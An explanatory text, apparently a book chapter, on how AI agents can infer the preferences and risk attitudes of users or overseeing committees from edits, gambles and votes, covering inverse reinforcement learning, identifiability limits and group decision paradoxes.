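A language model can write an inferred preference as a sentence that the user can read. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that works this way. The assistant drafts a summary or an email, and the user edits it. A language model compares the two versions and writes a short description of the preference that best explains the edits, such as a liking for bullet points. The assistant stores this description with a numerical representation of the source document. For a new document, it finds the most similar past documents, merges their descriptions and uses the result to write its draft.

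If the user changes little or nothing, the system treats this as confirmation and keeps the description it used for that draft. It does so partly because a language model prompted to explain an absence of edits would wrongly output that the user had no preference.

In tests over 200 documents, the language model GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preference depended on the type of document. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best versions of the system, which describes the preference in words, reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that was given past edits as examples, without any description of the preference behind them, reduced editing by about 20% for summaries and hardly at all for emails.

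However, the amount of editing was a poor guide to whether the system had found the right preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred description was closer to the user's true preference for that type of document than to the preferences for other types. Of the four versions they tested on emails, the one that needed the least editing did worst, passing this check only 36% of the time, when chance was 25%. The one that needed the most editing passed 49% of the time. Results varied a lot between runs, so this pattern may be partly luck.

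Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* by changing the model itself rather than its instructions. They point out that developers can use a single edit as an example to copy, as a preference for the new text over the old, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. Copying makes sense if the edited text is close to what the user wants. If the user fixed only the worst problems, the edited text is still better than the draft, so learning the preference may be safer.

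Their analysis assumes that users are more likely to change a worse text into a better one than the reverse, with the odds depending on how much better the new text is. This resembles the softmax assumption. Misra and colleagues prove that the methods' relative strengths depend on the user, the data and the range of policies the model can learn. They therefore train several versions of the agent and, during use, increasingly choose the one that needs the least editing. This combination did best in their tests, which again used simulated users. Because it selects for agents that need little editing, it may favour either a copier or an agent that has inferred the preference.

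Simulated users can make these systems look better than they are. Gröner and Chiou tested one assistant that saw past edits as examples and another that kept a list of inferred preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, both assistants needed only one edit to beat an assistant that learned nothing. With 30 real people, the examples produced no significant improvement across ten summaries. The list did, but only eight people used it, and all eight seemed to be just cutting sentences, possibly because they were tired.

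Real users also respond to the draft they are given, and may settle for an acceptable version of it rather than write the text they would like best. Gröner and Chiou found only a modest correlation (0.37) between how suitable people rated a summary and how closely their edited version matched it, so a light edit is weak evidence of approval.

Even a correct inference can be too vague to use. In one case, the language model correctly noted that "the user shortened the summary significantly" but did not record its length before or after the edit. Later summaries were no shorter.

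## Estimating an attitude to risk from accepted and rejected gambles

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people judge an uncertain plan by its average result. A learner that makes this assumption and measures results in dollars will misread the coin-flip committee. Whenever the committee insists on a sure sum below the flip's $50 average, the learner has to count the decision as a mistake. Under the softmax model, it will infer that the committee is unreliable. It will then keep gambling when offered those sums, because it estimates that gambling would leave the committee better off.

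A learner could instead estimate a utility for each sum of money, and the committee's caution would then appear as a curve. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prefer to keep two things apart: a reward function that describes the task and a utility function that describes the attitude to risk. A learner that knows the attitude on its own can apply it to a new task. They assume that a person chooses the policy with the highest value of

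E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each of H steps and U is the utility function. A flattening U again stands for caution, and a straight line means that only the average total matters.

In this model a decision can depend on what the person has already earned. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a choice between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. Someone who already has €1,000 may well gamble, while someone with nothing may prefer the €50. They asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do at each point in a five-step problem, and ten let their choices depend on their earnings so far. Neither a risk-neutral agent nor a CARA agent, whose caution does not depend on wealth, would do this. The sample is tiny and the choices were hypothetical, but the answers give some reason to doubt that a real committee would have a CARA preference.

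Lazzati and Metelli also prove that U makes no difference when the result of every action is certain, because the best plan is then the one with the largest total. So a committee's corrections give no evidence about its attitude to risk if it knew exactly what each action would lead to.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A utility function changes the values of outcomes but not their probabilities. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, argue that this models people poorly. Under such a model, slight caution about moderate sums implies extreme caution about large ones, as with the CARA committee that turns down an even chance of $1 million for the sake of $100. People also dislike unknown odds. Most would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whether red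 or black wins. No utility function for winning and losing can explain both preferences, since the first implies that the unknown urn has fewer red balls and the second that it has fewer black ones.

A risk measure is another way to represent caution. It turns an uncertain loss into a single number and can give the bad outcomes extra weight. Expected shortfall, which many researchers call conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Two projects with the same average can have very different shortfalls:

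| | 90% of the time | The other 10% | Average result | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | gains $100 | loses $200 or $1,000, equally often | gains $30 | loses $600 |
| Project B | gains $60 | loses $240 | gains $30 | loses $240 |

A risk-neutral committee would be indifferent between the projects, and one that cared about expected shortfall would choose B. If Z is the loss and α is the share of cases that count as the worst, the general formula is

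ES(Z) = minimum over r of { r + (1/α) E[max(Z − r, 0)] }

where the best r marks the point at which the worst cases begin. For project A, with α = 0.1 and r = $200, the formula gives 200 + 10 × (0.05 × 800) = $600.

Expected shortfall is one of the distortion risk measures, which adjust probabilities instead of values. For the worst 10% of outcomes, it multiplies the probability of losing at least a given amount by ten, up to a maximum of 100%. In project A, the 5% chance of losing $1,000 becomes 50%, and the 10% chance of losing at least $200 becomes 100%. The expected shortfall is again 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $200 = $600.

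Multiplying every outcome by ten also multiplies the expected shortfall by ten. Suppose a committee values a gamble at 76% of its average payoff plus 24% of its expected shortfall, the average payoff in its worst half. The worst half of a coin flip pays nothing, so a flip for $100 is worth 0.76 × 50 = $38 and a flip for $1,000 is worth $380. For this committee, the copier's 38% rule gives the correct value for every prize.

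Singh and colleagues were among the first to estimate risk measures from people's behaviour. Ten people followed a car in a driving simulator as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car randomly sped up, slowed down, changed lanes or did nothing new. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted a model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

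For a very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back, the model with a risk measure was about 22% more accurate than a risk-neutral model. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed risk-neutral, the two models were equally accurate. The cautious driver behaved as if the car ahead would slow down 50 to 85% of the time, when it actually did so 30% of the time, so the extra weight on that outcome could also reflect a mistaken belief about the odds.

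### What borderline decisions reveal

A committee's yes-or-no decisions also show how it weighs one kind of mistake against another. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse this under the name of inverse decision theory. Suppose the committee has to decide whether to block a software release that may be faulty. Let c be the cost of blocking a sound release and 1 − c the cost of letting a faulty one through. (Only the ratio of the costs affects the decision, so they can add up to 1.) If the probability of a fault is q, then

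expected cost of blocking = (1 − q)c

expected cost of releasing = q(1 − c)

Blocking is at least as good when (1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to

block if q ≥ c

A committee that starts blocking releases at a 20% chance of a fault therefore has c = 0.2, which means it considers releasing a faulty version four times as bad as blocking a sound one. The learner can estimate c by finding the probability at which the committee switches from releasing to blocking.

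Clear cases do not help to find c, because every committee decides them the same way. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, whom nobody would quarantine. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if every case is clear, no number of decisions is enough to find c.

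They also calculate how many decisions are enough when some cases are uncertain. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a learner needs at most

m = ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If the probability of a fault is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Uncertain cases far from the threshold add little. Any number of blocked releases with a 50% chance of a fault would show only that c is no more than 0.5.

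As an agent learns from corrections to avoid vetoes, it will probably bring the committee fewer borderline proposals, so the record may become less informative.

Inverse decision theory can also separate what people value from some of their mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell describe an emergency doctor who uses only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the learner is told which information the doctor ignores, it can find the doctor's c as easily as before. Otherwise, it needs more decisions and some further technical assumptions. The learner can then apply the doctor's c to all the available evidence, whereas an imitator would ignore the same information the doctor did.

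These results are theorems, and the researchers did not test them on people. The theorems assume that the learner knows the probability q in each case and that the decision maker minimises expected cost. A single c also can't show whether a committee becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. To find out, a learner would have to estimate c separately for small and large stakes. Laidlaw and Russell suggest a similar comparison to test for unfairness, between a doctor's c for patients with insurance and for those without.

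### Choosing the next question

In active questioning, a learner constructs choices and asks people what they would do, instead of waiting for informative cases to arise. People may judge a described choice differently from one they face in practice, which is one reason Laidlaw and Russell prefer to observe real decisions. But asking a hypothetical question about $1,000 avoids the losses a real mistake could cause.

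Suppose a learner has three candidates for the coin-flip committee's preference. The first is the CARA preference with a = 0.01, the second is the utility function u(x) = x^0.716, and the third is the mixture of average payoff and expected shortfall described above. All three fit the record of $100 flips. The table shows each gamble's certainty equivalent under each candidate.

| Gamble | CARA | u(x) = x^0.716 | Average and shortfall |
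|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | $69 | $380 | $380 |
| 10% chance of $100 | $6.53 | $4.02 | $7.60 |

Another question about a 50% chance of $100 would be useless. The learner can separate CARA from the other two candidates by offering a choice between the $1,000 flip and a sure sum between $69 and $380. Sums near either end of this range make poor questions because a committee that is almost indifferent might choose either option.

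Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, measure how well a question separates two candidates by multiplying two regrets. Each regret is how much worse one candidate's choice would be by the other candidate's standards. For a sure sum of s dollars, measured in certainty equivalents, the product is

(s − 69)(380 − s)

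which is largest halfway between the two thresholds, at about $225. If the committee takes the $225, only CARA remains. If it gambles, the learner still has to separate the other two candidates, and no 50% gamble for a single prize will do it, because both value such gambles at 38% of the prize. It can change the odds instead, and offer $5.80 or a 10% chance of $100. Someone with the x^0.716 utility function would take the sure sum, and someone with the mixed preference would gamble. With reliable answers, the learner needs at most two questions.

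Cheng and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated agent. The learner started with 36 candidate models of the agent's preferences, which differed in how they valued outcomes and how much weight they gave the worst ones. Each round, it asked one of 500 possible questions, then lowered each candidate's probability according to how far the agent's answer fell short of the best option under that candidate. One version of the learner chose the question that best separated the two most probable candidates. Another considered how well each question separated every pair, weighted by the candidates' probabilities.

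Both versions found the agent's attitude to risk much faster than random questions, which took up to 5,000 rounds. But the simulated agent always gave the answer that was best by its own standards, and people don't always do that.

*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) starts with every utility curve that rises, never gets steeper and stays within a limit on its slope, rather than with a list of candidates. The curves are scaled so that the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The curves still possible give each sure sum a range of utilities. The learner offers a choice between the sure sum with the widest range and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with the chance of winning set at the midpoint of that range. The gamble's expected utility equals the chance of winning, so either answer halves the range.

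In their worked example, the best outcome is $1,000, and the person first chooses between a sure $100 and a 55% chance of $1,000. Before the answer, the utility of $100 could be anything from 0.1 to 1, while the utility of $700 could only be between 0.7 and 1, so a question about $700 would teach the learner less. The person's true preference, with a = 0.0095, is almost the same as the coin-flip committee's CARA preference. It gives $100 a utility of 0.61, so the person takes the sure $100, and the learner now knows that its utility is at least 0.55.

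Chen and colleagues prove that this method eventually finds the true curve. The guarantee is weak, since in a case like this one it takes about 4,400 questions to ensure an error below 0.1. In simulations, the method narrowed the possibilities much faster than one that picked sure sums at random. The method also assumes that every answer is correct, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true curve.

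The method would also fail for a committee with the mixed preference, because no utility curve can represent that preference for every gamble. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) uses similar questions to estimate both how people value outcomes and how they weight probabilities. It treats gains and losses separately. For losses, the person chooses between a sure loss and a chance of the worst loss. The choice shows whether the weight they give to that chance exceeds the harm they see in the sure loss.

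### Learning from unreliable answers

Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for frequent mistakes. Their learner starts by assigning equal probabilities to a list of distortion risk measures. It usually asks the question that best separates the two leading candidates, as measured by the same product of regrets that Cheng and colleagues use. Occasionally it picks two candidates at random instead, so that an early mistake does not permanently rule out the right one.

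The learner updates these probabilities much as Bayes' rule would, giving a weight of about 0.55 to each candidate that agrees with the answer and about 0.45 to each one that doesn't. When two candidates disagree about a question, one answer therefore changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.22.

Small changes add up if the person is right more often than wrong. If someone chooses correctly 60% of the time, then after 100 questions that separate two candidates, the true one will on average have 60 answers in its favour and 40 against. That lead of 20 answers makes it about 55 times as probable as the other (1.22 to the 20th power). Someone who was right 90% of the time would produce the same lead in about 25 questions. At 60% accuracy, a fairly ordinary run of bad answers would halve the lead and reduce the odds to about 7 to 1.

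Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated choosers. They used 19 candidate measures and built the questions from past losses on the shares of 100 large American companies. Even when the chooser was right only 60% of the time, the learner began to identify the true measure after about 100 rounds.

That would still be a lot to ask of a real committee. A sample question in the paper lists the losses of two portfolios, each at 11 probability levels, and Liu and colleagues name fatigue as a cause of inconsistent answers. The simulated chooser with 60% accuracy also made its mistakes at random. If a committee consistently misread the tables, more questions would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

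The true preference may also be missing from the list. When this happened in the simulations, the learner settled on a similar candidate, and in some tests it gave that candidate a probability of almost 100%. For example, when the chooser cared about the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, the learner settled on the average loss in the worst 10%. For project A, the average loss is $1,000 in the worst 5% of cases and $600 in the worst 10%, so an agent that relied on the learner's answer would understate the loss the chooser cared about by 40%.

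## Why one record of decisions fits several preferences

A learner may be unsure of a committee's preference because it has seen too few decisions, or because no number of decisions of that kind would be enough to determine it. Economists say data identify a preference if unlimited data of the same kind would rule out every other preference.

The committee accepts the $100 coin flip over a sure $37 and refuses it when the sure sum is $39. If its preference is CARA, a lies between about 0.0091 and 0.0109, and a $1,000 flip is worth between $64 and $76. Offers in cents would narrow both ranges. Under the utility function u(x) = x^0.716, which also fits the record, that flip is worth $380. No number of further decisions about $100 flips would show which function is right.

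### Caution or pessimism

The committee may instead be risk-neutral but believe that the flip pays off only 38% of the time. It would then value a $100 flip at $38 and make every decision in the record. To extend the example to other odds, we can assume that this committee multiplies every stated chance of winning by 0.76. The table shows each gamble's certainty equivalent.

| Gamble | CARA, a = 0.01 | u(x) = x^0.716 | Risk-neutral pessimist |
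|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $38 | $38 | $38 |
| 50% chance of $1,000 | $69 | $380 | $380 |
| 90% chance of $100 | $84 | $86 | $68 |
| 90% chance of $1,000 | $230 | $863 | $684 |

As with the earlier candidates, raising the stakes distinguishes CARA from the other two, and changing the odds tells those two apart. If the choice were between a sure $75 and a 90% chance of $100, a committee with the power function would gamble, while the pessimists would take the $75.

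The choice of odds also matters. A committee that mixes average payoff with expected shortfall, as in the earlier example, values a gamble on a single prize just as the pessimists do when the chance of winning is 50% or less, because the worst half of the outcomes then pays nothing. But when the chance is 90%, the committee values the $100 gamble at $88.

These explanations call for different behaviour from an agent. Suppose it can take $400 or flip a fair coin for a chance at $1,000. A committee with the power function would take the $400, and so should its agent, because caution is part of what that committee wants. The pessimists would also take the $400, but only because they underestimate the chance of winning. They want the highest average payoff, so if they knew the coin was fair, they would gamble for an average of $500. An agent that copies their decision therefore earns them $100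 less on average than gambling would.

So an agent should respect the committee's caution but may correct a false belief, for example by showing the committee how often such flips have paid off. The agent should also allow that it may be wrong itself, since the committee may know that the people who run the game sometimes refuse to pay.

### A copied rule can be the right one

The copier's 38% rule is exactly what the power function recommends for a 50% flip. If S is the sure sum that is as good as a flip for a prize of M dollars, then

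S^0.716 = 0.5 × M^0.716

S = 0.5^(1/0.716) × M ≈ 0.38M

The copier would serve such a committee perfectly at every prize, while the learner that inferred CARA would accept $70 in place of a $1,000 flip that the committee values at $380. Behaviour on past cases therefore cannot define the difference between copying and understanding. For this committee, even new prizes would not distinguish the copier from a learner that had inferred the power function.

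Changing the odds would distinguish the copier from an agent that had inferred the power function. The copier's rule does not include the chance of winning, so it takes $38 over a 90% chance of $100. The other agent would apply the power function to the new odds, value the gamble at $86 and turn down the $38. The two agents differ in how their decisions would change if the facts changed, so developers have to vary the facts to find out which one they have.

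### How economists handle the problem

Economists use reduced-form models to summarise behaviour and structural models to estimate the preferences and beliefs behind it. As Rawat and Rust explain, a reduced-form model can predict the effects of some new policies if past policies varied enough. Denmark's car tax had not varied enough, so the study of Danish car buyers used a structural model.

A summary of behaviour still can't show whether people would be better off under another policy. The finding that a lower car tax would benefit most Danes depended on an estimate of what Danes want. Similarly, a model of the committee's decisions can't show whether different decisions would suit the committee better.

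Structural models need assumptions in return. Consider a problem with ten situations and three possible actions in each. Rawat and Rust count 321 unknowns in a person's rewards, beliefs and the weight they give to the future, but complete knowledge of the person's behaviour provides only 20 independent numbers. Economists make up the difference with assumptions, such as that the reward follows a simple formula or that people's beliefs match the true probabilities (rational expectations). A learner that assumed rational expectations would have to conclude that the pessimistic committee was cautious.

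Researchers can also assume the preference and infer the beliefs. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game they are serving in. Rawat and Rust cite a study that used this assumption to estimate how servers think the direction of a serve affects their chances.

Another approach is to fix the value of one action in every situation. In a study of readers of serial fiction, the researchers set the value of giving up on the story to zero, and could then estimate the value of reading on. For a committee, the natural choice would be to set the value of doing nothing to zero, but this could be wrong because a veto may take up the committee's time or lose a customer's goodwill. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong fixed value can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people do next.

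### Different rewards behind the same choices

Computer scientists ran into this problem as soon as they tried to infer rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that there are many. They always include a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is then equally good. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the worse ones by as wide a margin as possible, which gives the learner a definite answer but not necessarily the true reward function.

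Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding 1 to each outcome's utility changes no decision. Other differences don't affect decisions until circumstances change. Suppose a committee must choose between two suppliers and values an on-time delivery at 100 points.

| Supplier | Cost | Chance of on-time delivery | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 90% | 60 |
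| B | 10 | 60% | 50 |

The committee chooses A. A learner could conclude either that the committee cares about cost and punctuality, or that hiring A is worth 60 points in itself, hiring B is worth 50, and deliveries are worth nothing. Both explanations predict the same choices, even under the softmax model, because A leads by 10 points either way. If B's chance of delivering on time then rises to 80%, B is worth 70 points under the first explanation, so an agent that learned that explanation will switch to B, while an agent that learned the second will stay with A.

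The general formula, which Rawat and Rust give in a slightly different notation, is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here r is the true reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, γ is the weight on the future, and h can be any function. The new reward r′ adds a bonus for reaching a situation and subtracts it when the person leaves. In the supplier example, γ is 1 and h is 100 for an on-time delivery and zero otherwise, which shifts the value of a delivery onto the choice of supplier. The two rewards lead to the same behaviour as long as the probabilities stay the same, but may lead to different behaviour if the probabilities change.

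A learner can even turn pure copying into a reward function by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the committee takes it. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly. The reward contains no information beyond the behaviour, so an agent that maximises it is still a copier, though its developers could truthfully say it maximises an inferred reward.

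The ambiguity does no harm for some purposes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, without recovering that reward. The method works when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as cost and delay. If the agent matches the expert's average total for every feature, it earns the same score whatever the weights are. But this only helps in the environment where the expert worked.

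Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant to walk from demonstrations, then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a reward tied to its original body, but it learned to crawl with a reward that the researchers had separated from the way the body moved. The proof that this separation works assumes that an action always has the same effect in a given situation and that the reward depends only on the situation, not on the action, and the supplier example meets neither condition.

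### One environment leaves many attitudes to risk

Lazzati and Metelli prove similar limits for attitudes to risk, even when the learner already knows the reward for every action. Behaviour in one environment generally fits a range of utility functions, and two of those functions may have no best plan in common once the odds or the rewards change. For example, the CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) function and the power function rank $100 and a coin flip for $1,000 in opposite orders.

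The ambiguity can also hurt performance in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case in which two utility functions fit the record equally well, but a plan that is almost perfect by one is much worse by the other. An agent that chose the wrong function and planned slightly imperfectly could therefore do badly on familiar tasks. A good copier would avoid this problem because it would reproduce the original decisions without choosing a utility function.

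Records from several environments help identify the true utility function because it has to fit all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if a learner knew all of someone's best plans in every possible environment, only one utility function would fit them. A committee can't rule on every possible gamble, but the table of certainty equivalents suggests that rulings on a few well-chosen ones can eliminate many utility functions.

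### Mistakes that look like preferences

The results on utility functions assume that people pursue their preferences competently and know the odds. Without such assumptions, even varied gambles may not be enough to identify those preferences. Suppose the pessimists become more suspicious as the prize grows, believing that a fair-looking flip pays off 49% of the time for $10, 38% for $100 and 7% for $1,000. They now decide almost exactly as the CARA committee does at all three prizes. Such beliefs are plausible, since many people would suspect a trick if a stranger offered them an even chance of a large sum. A learner could make this explanation fit any number of new gambles by adjusting the supposed belief each time.

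Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalise this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person's behaviour using a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward into decisions, including mistakes. For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. An agent could therefore predict a person's every decision in every situation and still not know what the person wants.

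One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the betting and gives the money to whoever has the better hand. Her call is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them.

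When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure, such as that the committee wants nothing and follows fixed habits, or that it wants only to make the exact decisions it makes. Each needs a program only a little longer than one that reproduces the committee's behaviour.

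A realistic account must also describe human biases. In one experiment, seeing the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of their preferences would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that any realistic account is more complex than the absurd ones.

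This conjecture is open to challenge. If the aims and biases described in a realistic account are what produce the committee's behaviour, that account might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, even if it is long. A similar argument would suggest that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which many people would find hard to accept.

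Another result from Armstrong and Mindermann is harder to dismiss. An account in which all of the committee's values are reversed, and it always does the opposite of what would serve the reversed values, fits the decisions just as well as the realistic account. It is also hardly any longer, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore gives a learner little reason to think that a committee likes what it chooses.

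Which of these explanations is correct matters when an agent tries to satisfy the committee's values better than the committee does. An agent that only predicts decisions can ignore the question, because all the explanations predict the same decisions.

### Overseers who are still learning

A committee new to supervising an agent will make some mistakes that it later stops making. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from people who are still learning. Its example is a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

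The first assumption is only that the person's average loss per decision, compared with the best choice, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the situation never changes, an observer can find the person's favourite option by copying. If it always treats the person's latest choice as the favourite, its total loss is at most 1 more than the person's, with each decision worth between 0 and 1.

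But the observer may never learn what the person thinks of the other options. In the proof, a person picks the first option every time. This person might value only that option or might value all of them equally, and further observation would not show which. If the first option became unavailable, the observer would not know what to choose instead.

The observer can learn more if the person follows the softmax model and their estimates of each option's value become accurate over time. The person then chooses each inferior option at a rate that depends on its value. For example, suppose a committee settles into choosing supplier A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. With β = 1, A is worth ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 more than B, and B is worth ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69 more than C.

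In this model, the committee's mistakes reveal preferences that perfect decisions would have hidden. But the observer has to know how reliable the committee is, because if β were 2, both differences would be half as large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the softmax model does not capture the limits of human reasoning.

### Assumptions, varied cases and stated reasons

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others value and what counts as a mistake, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They hope that with a few simple assumptions and enough data, a machine could infer the rest.

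Fairly mild assumptions rule out many explanations. If the committee usually prefers better options to worse ones, it does not hate everything it chooses. If any pessimism it has is the same for every prize, its suspicions can't imitate CARA by growing with larger prizes. Decisions about the $1,000 flip and the 90% gamble would then distinguish the three explanations in the table. The second assumption might be false, but developers can at least state it and ask the committee about it.

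Varied cases work best when combined with such assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough to identify a reward function, apart from a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. It would help to watch Alice play a hand when she knew Bob's cards. If she called when she was sure to win and folded when she was sure to lose, nearly everyone would conclude that she wanted the money.

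An agent may also not need to identify its overseers' exact preference, because some predictions are the same under every preference that fits the record. Offered $600 or a coin flip for $1,000, all three committees in the table would take the $600, and so would the pessimists if they learned that the coin was fair. An agent that was unsure which committee it served could safely take the $600 too.

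Estimated preferences can be useful despite these limits. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%. New trips are probably much like old ones, though, so this is a weak test of whether the estimated preferences would still apply in unfamiliar conditions.

The committee can also explain its decisions. "We can't afford to lose" suggests caution, while "these flips hardly ever pay" suggests pessimism. The forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that a machine start from the preferences people reveal in their choices, and count something as a bias only if they would call it one themselves. Someone who procrastinates and wishes they didn't would count as biased. Someone who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy would not, because they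 would defend the choice, even though it depends on which other slices are on the plate. By this test, a pessimistic committee would presumably disown its decisions once it saw that the coin was fair, while a cautious one would stand by them.

The post notes that a machine could influence people's answers by choosing which questions to ask, and suggests relying on evidence from before it could have had any influence. People's explanations can also be wrong when no machine has influenced them. A committee member who simply dislikes gambling may find it easier to say that the odds are poor. The agent can check that explanation against other decisions. If the committee discounts the odds as the pessimists do, it should take a sure $75 over a 90% chance of $100.

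## Corrections made by a committee

So far, the coin-flip committee has behaved like one person. Even one person's record can fit several preferences, but a group's record also depends on how its members combine their views. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Collective Wisdom* that a group can form judgements only if it has a procedure for doing so, such as a vote or a structured discussion. The committee's preference may therefore change when its procedure does, even if each member's own preferences stay the same.

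### Three members and one coin flip

Suppose the committee's three members all have CARA preferences but different values of a. The agent can take a sure $30 or flip a coin for $100.

| Member | a | Certainty equivalent of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.002 | about $47.50 | gamble |
| Ben | 0.01 | about $38 | gamble |
| Cleo | 0.05 | about $14 | take the $30 |

The committee gambles if the majority decides, but takes the $30 if every member must agree to gamble. An agent that averaged the three values of a would get 0.0207, which makes the flip worth about $28, so it would also take the $30. If it instead averaged the three certainty equivalents, it would get about $33 and gamble.

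A learner that treats the committee as one person will infer whatever preference the voting rule produces. Under majority rule, Ben is always on the winning side in choices between a sure sum and a coin flip for $100, so the learner infers a = 0.01. If gambles need everyone's consent, it infers a = 0.05 from the same three people.

A committee of three Bens would also produce the same record as the majority. But replacing Cleo with someone like Ada raises the majority's threshold from $38 to $47.50, while replacing one of the three Bens with someone like Ada leaves that committee's threshold at $38.

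Telling the learner the official voting rule may not be enough. *Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2010) fitted four models to the interest-rate decisions of five central banks. In one model, a change needed a large majority. In the others, the chairman controlled the agenda, the chairman had absolute power, or the median member decided. The large-majority model fitted best at all five banks, although their formal procedures differ. The paper concludes that the committees share unwritten rules.

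The pattern of winning proposals can also mislead a learner. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, always adopts its chair's proposal, and few members dissent. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, found that no chair can move far from the median view. Presumably the chair proposes what the others will accept. A learner that saw only the proposals and votes might conclude that only the chair's preference matters.

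### Majority verdicts that conflict

In the coin-flip example, majority rule at least gives the committee one consistent preference. It may not do so when several questions are linked. Suppose the committee's policy is to release a software update only if the update is safe and customers need it now. Its members vote as follows:

| Member | Is it safe? | Do customers need it now? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
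| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for a release, and a majority also rejects the release. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List (2012) describes it as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, an 18th-century puzzle about voting.

An agent trained on the majority's answers to the first two questions would release the update, while an agent trained on the final verdicts would hold it back. More data would not show which agent has understood the committee, so the members have to decide whether the agent should follow the majority's answers or the final verdicts.

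Condorcet's paradox causes a similar problem for preferences. Suppose the members rank three options like this:

- Ada: release now, test first, cancel
- Ben: test first, cancel, release now
- Cleo: cancel, release now, test first

The committee prefers releasing to testing, testing to cancelling, and cancelling to releasing, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because releasing would need both a higher and a lower utility than cancelling. A learner that uses the softmax model would give all three options the same utility and treat every verdict as a random choice between equals.

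If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option it held back always wins. An agent trained to copy these verdicts would therefore learn as much about the order of the votes as about the members.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI training combines people's preferences, describes an approach called a maximal lottery, which preserves the disagreement. It picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or mixture of options would beat the lottery on average in a majority vote. In this example, it picks each option a third of the time. Many committees would object to deciding a software release by lot, but the probabilities don't depend on the order of the votes.

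### Combining values and beliefs

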